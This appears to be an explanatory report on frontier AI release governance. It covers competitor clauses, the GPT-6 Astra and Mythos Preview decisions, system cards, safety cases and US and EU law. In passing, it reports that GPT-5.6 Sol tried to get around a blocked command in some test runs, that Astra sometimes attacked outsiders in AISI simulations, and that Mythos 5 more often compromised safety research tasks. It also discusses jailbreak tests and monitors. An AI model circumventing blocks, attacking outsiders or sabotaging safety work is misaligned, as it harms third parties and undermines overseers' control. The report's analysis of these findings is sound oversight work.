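OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition would still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall almost to the other developer's level.

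Google DeepMind's clause has no such minimum. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a similar one is available with few safeguards. The weakness is that two developers can use this reasoning about each other. Each may be right that withdrawing its own model alone would change little, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the industry.

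Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it rolled back its promise to pause if its protections fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that promise originally covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

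Some of Anthropic's clauses about competitors also require it to be more careful. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses that lead. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. These promises apply only to models above Anthropic's threshold for AI research capability. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at reasonable cost, though not necessarily to delay a release for it.

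Amazon has no clause about competitors, but the wording of its thresholds may have a similar effect. The thresholds measure how much a model helps an attacker beyond existing tools and published research, with no set date for the comparison. As competitors release stronger models, these could count as existing tools, and Amazon's own model would seem to add less. OpenAI avoids this in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

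### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. No law required OpenAI to delay the release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to do so.

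OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that, for a Critical model, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

By 18 August, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, which it would revise.

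On 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Because OpenAI announced both conclusions together, Astra was never officially Critical without adequate safeguards, the situation in which the rule to halt would have applied most clearly. OpenAI had already slowed down because of a suspicion, which was more cautious than waiting for a formal finding, but it had also continued some development while it worked out what the Critical standard should be.

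The announcement required the safeguards to "robustly prevent" serious misuse and quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it set no maximum acceptable failure rate. OpenAI supported its conclusion with test results, such as Astra refusing 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, but readers cannot tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

On 3 September, OpenAI began a phased release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access would at first be limited to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. But Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days is enough time to notice a crash or many false alarms, but hardly enough for a large organisation to find and repair the flaws that Astra could exploit.

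OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions for longer. It acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on defending systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted. For ordinary users, a monitor can pause a task it flags as possibly unauthorised. In ChatGPT, a person can then review the action and let the agent continue, but in the developer interface the task stops.

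### Mythos Preview, withheld without a rule

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its policy did not require this, because the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in sensitive positions and automated research, but not cyberattacks. OpenAI, which did have a threshold for cyberattacks, released a model that had crossed it.

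This shows that a written threshold by itself does little to settle whether to release a model. It doesn't show that one company was more careful than the other, because the two models were not equally well protected. OpenAI had spent weeks building safeguards for Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use in June with safeguards of its own. When a policy has a gap, a company can be stricter than the policy requires. Anthropic made this explicit on 2 April, when it amended its policy to say that it might pause development or deployment even where its commitments about competitors did not apply. But a company can also end a voluntary restriction whenever it chooses, without showing that it has met any condition.

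### Changes that need a new decision

A release decision covers a particular model used in a particular way, and developers keep changing both. OpenAI's framework requires a review for every new frontier model it plans to release, and for any agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, even if only its staff will use it. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding a major feature, also requires a review if it makes the earlier assessment out of date. Small updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) need a review only if their abilities rise unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

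Google DeepMind compares versions after each round of post-training. It requires a full new assessment only if a version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may run a lighter set of tests to check the second condition. Its alert thresholds also leave a margin for capability gains between full assessments. Amazon re-evaluates a model before major updates that could meaningfully improve its underlying abilities.

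Anthropic publishes a general risk assessment every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. A series of modest improvements might never trigger that extra analysis, but the next regular assessment would include them.

All these rules mainly cover gains in ability, so they could miss a change like the one in GPT-4o. That update made the model worse for someone in distress to talk to, but no better at building weapons or breaking into computers. Only a separate review of behaviour would have caught the problem.

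Extra computation is a harder case. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 along with GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that the system card covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, although Pro was probably the best system in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They had noticed the gap after accidentally running a biology test on an earlier Pro model, which cost $6,000 and produced unexpectedly high scores.

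They soon corrected part of the post, saying that Pro was probably the same model with software around it that makes several attempts and selects the best answer, and that OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since o3-pro. A commenter defended OpenAI, arguing that if it has shown that a model is safe even when attackers build their own software around it, OpenAI's software cannot make it unsafe. Mahajan and the co-author replied that OpenAI had itself tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, because extra computation could raise the scores and the model was close to the High threshold. They could not find out whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. They also thought this model was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

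The defence is sound only if the original tests allowed for that much extra computation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. With ten independent attempts and a perfect way to choose among them, it would succeed 97% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts are not fully independent and selection is imperfect, but a model could still score below a threshold with one attempt and above it with ten. OpenAI's own framework calls for testing with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. A developer that follows this rule does not need to repeat every test for a Pro version, but it should publish at least one result showing that the original tests covered what the Pro version can do.

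### Judging one's own product

Under each of these policies, the company that profits from a release also decides whether it is safe enough. Companies face considerable pressure to release. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and OpenAI launched Astra claiming it surpassed Anthropic's best models.

Stelling and colleagues found few formal protections against this pressure. The 12 companies had a median overall score of 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Most companies described no senior officer responsible for risk, and seven got no marks for involving internal auditors. Wording such as "may consider" left many important decisions open. These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, not how they behaved, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. A company that adopted the best existing practice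 on every point would have scored 54%, so a large part of the weakness was not due to immature science. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, where companies could copy methods from older industries.

An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the 2025 version for its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In the Astra decision, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient without saying what would have been insufficient, which supports this objection.

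Developers reply that they know their models best and that fixed rules written a year in advance can prove too strict or too lenient, as the missing cyber threshold at Anthropic illustrates. They have also acted against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. These cases are good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine the outcome, but weaker evidence about the next decision, when the delay may be longer or a competitor closer behind.

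The law now gives these promises some force, but only a limited amount. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions, including practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the one to halt development.

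Anthropic provides for outside review of its reasoning. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must not depend entirely on AI developers for their income, and they may publish their criticism. So far, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk assessment covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the assessment's public version omits important information. The timing also limits what a reviewer can prevent. Anthropic may send the assessment up to a week after its board receives it, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. The process could take 37 days, ten more than OpenAI took between its first public warning about Astra and the release.

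## Recording the decision

The people who investigate a problem with a released model are often not the people who approved its release, so they need a record of what the approvers knew and why they went ahead. The record should identify the exact model and test versions, and give each result with its uncertainty, as well as the limits and the date they were set. It should also list any exceptions, the remaining risk, who approved the release, and the conditions and expiry date of the approval.

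Here is a short record for an invented credit model at an invented bank:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Loan default classifier, version 14, replacing version 13. Hashes of weights, input code and settings attached |
| Approved use | Scoring personal-loan applications. Staff make the final decision |
| Test | 10,000 loans made in 2024, test set 6, run on 9 November 2026 |
| Limits, set on 2 November | Accuracy no more than 0.5 points below version 13 overall, and no more than 2 points below for applicants under 25 |
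| Overall result | 95.8% against 96.0%. Lower end of 95% interval for the difference: −0.48 points. Passed |
| Result for under-25s | 400 applicants. Version 14 alone right on 12, version 13 alone on 14. Lower end: −2.6 points. Failed |
| Exception | Released despite the failed limit. Staff will review every refusal of an applicant under 25 |
| Remaining risk | No test on loans made after 2024. Scores may be too optimistic in a recession |
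| Approval | Head of credit risk, 16 November 2026. The lead data scientist objected to the exception |
| Conditions | 5% of applications for two weeks. Return to version 13 if refusals rise by more than a fifth |
| Expires | 31 May 2027, or on any change to the weights, inputs or cut-off score |

The bank set its limits a week before the test, so nobody can have chosen them to fit the results. The two versions differed by only two correct answers among the under-25s, and about 780 applicants with the same pattern of results would have been enough to pass. Without these numbers, an investigator reading an entry that said only "failed, waived" could not have told whether the bank had too little data or had ignored evidence of harm.

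### Registries and model cards

A model registry can collect much of this record automatically. When a training run finishes, the pipeline adds a new version with its files and hashes, the code and data that produced it, and its test scores. The version stays "pending" until a person or program approves or rejects it, and the release system installs only approved versions. An approval log records the name, time and reason for each change of status. The log should accept new entries but no edits, so that nobody can change the record of a decision after it goes wrong.

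Registries store facts much better than they store the reasoning behind a decision. The software can block approval of a model until someone enters a reason for an exception, but it will accept an entry that explains nothing, such as "agreed on call".

A registry is mainly for the team that runs the model. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card for people outside the team, a short document covering the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and results for different groups. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs breaks down the errors by age and gender. A buyer can learn from such a card whether the model suits a particular job, but usually not why its developer thought it was ready for release. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have adopted these cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically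 list the ways people could misuse their models.

### System cards and the reports behind them

System cards apply the same idea to a whole system and are much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages. Anthropic notes which model it used for each test, and it tested the final snapshots unless it states otherwise.

Each score should be recorded with the versions of both the test and the model. The main part of the Astra card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. An appendix that OpenAI added 19 days later, after slightly updating the test, reports 7.3%. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch.

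A system card may leave out much of what the approvers read. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used the internal report in making its recommendation, and the company's leadership used it in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch.

OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. For cybersecurity, it named the catastrophes it considered: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For biology, it developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It published none of them but showed them to selected outsiders, who gave feedback.

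The public summary gives the conclusion without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the group was unanimous or attached conditions. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the name of a pathogen, but OpenAI could probably publish these two facts without helping them.

Internal reports can also record weaknesses in the tests. In an October 2024 note in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It had disclosed this in its internal Capability Report. Anthropic thought the tests probably had not greatly underestimated the model, but an outsider needs to know about such a gap before relying on a low score.

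### Risk reports

A system card describes one release, whereas Anthropic's risk reports assess its models together every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each report covers every model that was public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

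In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its previous account of them, and reconsider internal deployments it made between reports. If staff start using a model the day after one report's coverage date, the next report could be seven months away. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days only if it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

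Anthropic may remove sensitive material from the public version of the report, but it must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. This is a useful check, although they all work for the company that wrote the report.

### Safety cases

Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. It starts with that conclusion and sets out what would have to be true for it to hold, whereas the records described so far mostly work from test results to a conclusion. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

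In a safety case for Astra's cyber risk, for example, OpenAI cannot argue that the model lacks the ability, because it found that Astra has it. OpenAI would have to argue that refusals, classifiers and account bans stop malicious users, with the jailbreak tests as the main evidence. To cover harm without a malicious user, it would have to argue that Astra rarely exceeds its instructions and that a monitor catches it when it does.

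Astra's clean record in the honeypot test supports the claim that it rarely exceeds its instructions. AISI's simulations, in which it sometimes attacked outsiders, count against that claim. A developer writing a safety case would have to show that the monitor stops such attacks, or explain why the simulations are a poor guide to real use. In a system card, the developer can report both results in separate sections without reconciling them.

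Anthropic has written something similar about sabotage. Under its policy in early 2026, once a model crossed a threshold for automated research, the company had to argue that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but this was becoming harder to establish and the assessments were more subjective than it would like, so it wrote a sabotage risk report anyway and published a version for outsiders.

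A safety case can be biased because its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to find where the argument fails.

### Corrections

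Developers also have to correct their records, and readers need to know what kind of change each correction makes. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on the HealthBench tests of health answers because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, 4.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The card's change log doesn't give the old score, so someone with only the current version can't tell the size or direction of the error. The error probably had little bearing on the decision about Astra's cyber risk, but readers have to work that out themselves.

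On 9 September, OpenAI changed how it interpreted Astra's alignment results. It clarified which tests it had built after training and expanded the section on their limits. The new text warns that a test without failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and tells readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. These points already applied on 3 September, when the first readers saw the same results with fewer warnings.

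On 25 June 2026, 16 days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low". It explained in the changelog that it was correcting the summary to match the detailed section, which already had "very low". Without that explanation, Anthropic would appear to have lowered its risk estimate after release for no stated reason.

Some of the other corrections to that card affected what the results meant. Charts in three sections said "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the two have different safeguards. Anthropic had also described a change to the grading of one test that it made only after producing the published scores. Another entry, from 11 June, recorded a change in the product. Anthropic had altered a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, so that such requests now go to an Opus model.

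The most useful log entry gives the old value, the new value, the cause and whether the correction would have changed the decision. Changes to release policies need to be logged in the same way. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy sensibly or weakened it.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to regulators on request. Credit scoring comes under separate rules for high-risk systems, with their own documentation duties and a later timetable.

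For general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, a developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a model report, normally by the time they put the model on the market. They have to explain why the risks are acceptable, how they decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasoning. That last requirement serves much the same purpose as the expiry entry in the invented bank's record. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

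California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers can use a system card as the transparency report if it contains this information.

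Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest mistake, such as writing "low" instead of "very low", is therefore unlikely to violate it.

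Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. The public does not see these summaries. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

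New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The transparency report and redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely match California's. But developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

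Both states define catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, so an assessment that used only OpenAI's definition could miss a risk the laws cover. This is one reason companies need separate compliance documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

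In other respects, the two states require less than the invented bank recorded. Neither requires the transparency report to include the uncertainty of the results, the approver's name or an expiry date. A developer can therefore comply without giving an investigator much of the reasoning behind a release.

### Outside reviews of the records

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed public documents and answers to a company survey, using evidence up to 3 June. The overall score is the average of their assessments, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0. The area closest to documentation is information sharing:

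| Company | Overall | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D− |

These grades are only a rough guide to the quality of the records. The information sharing grade covers whether a company publishes its system prompts and reports serious incidents, but also whether it answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company with excellent test records could still lose marks on those points. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed. The evidence also predates the Fable 5 and Astra cards.

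*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without giving scores. The reviewers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They found similar problems at the other companies, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contamination and comparisons with rival models.

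Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic led with a reassuring conclusion and reported declines in safety further down. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card includes that finding, but its executive summary leaves it out and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. The criticism therefore seems fair. It is weaker for another of Simula's examples, the model's poorer handling of self-harm, which the summary does mention.

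Stelling and colleagues' review of company safety policies is the easiest of the three to check. They rated companies on 65 weighted criteria, and Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. For each of the 780 ratings, they published the score, their reasoning, any supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement, so a company can dispute a specific entry. But to find out whether companies kept their written commitments, a reviewer would need internal records of their decisions.
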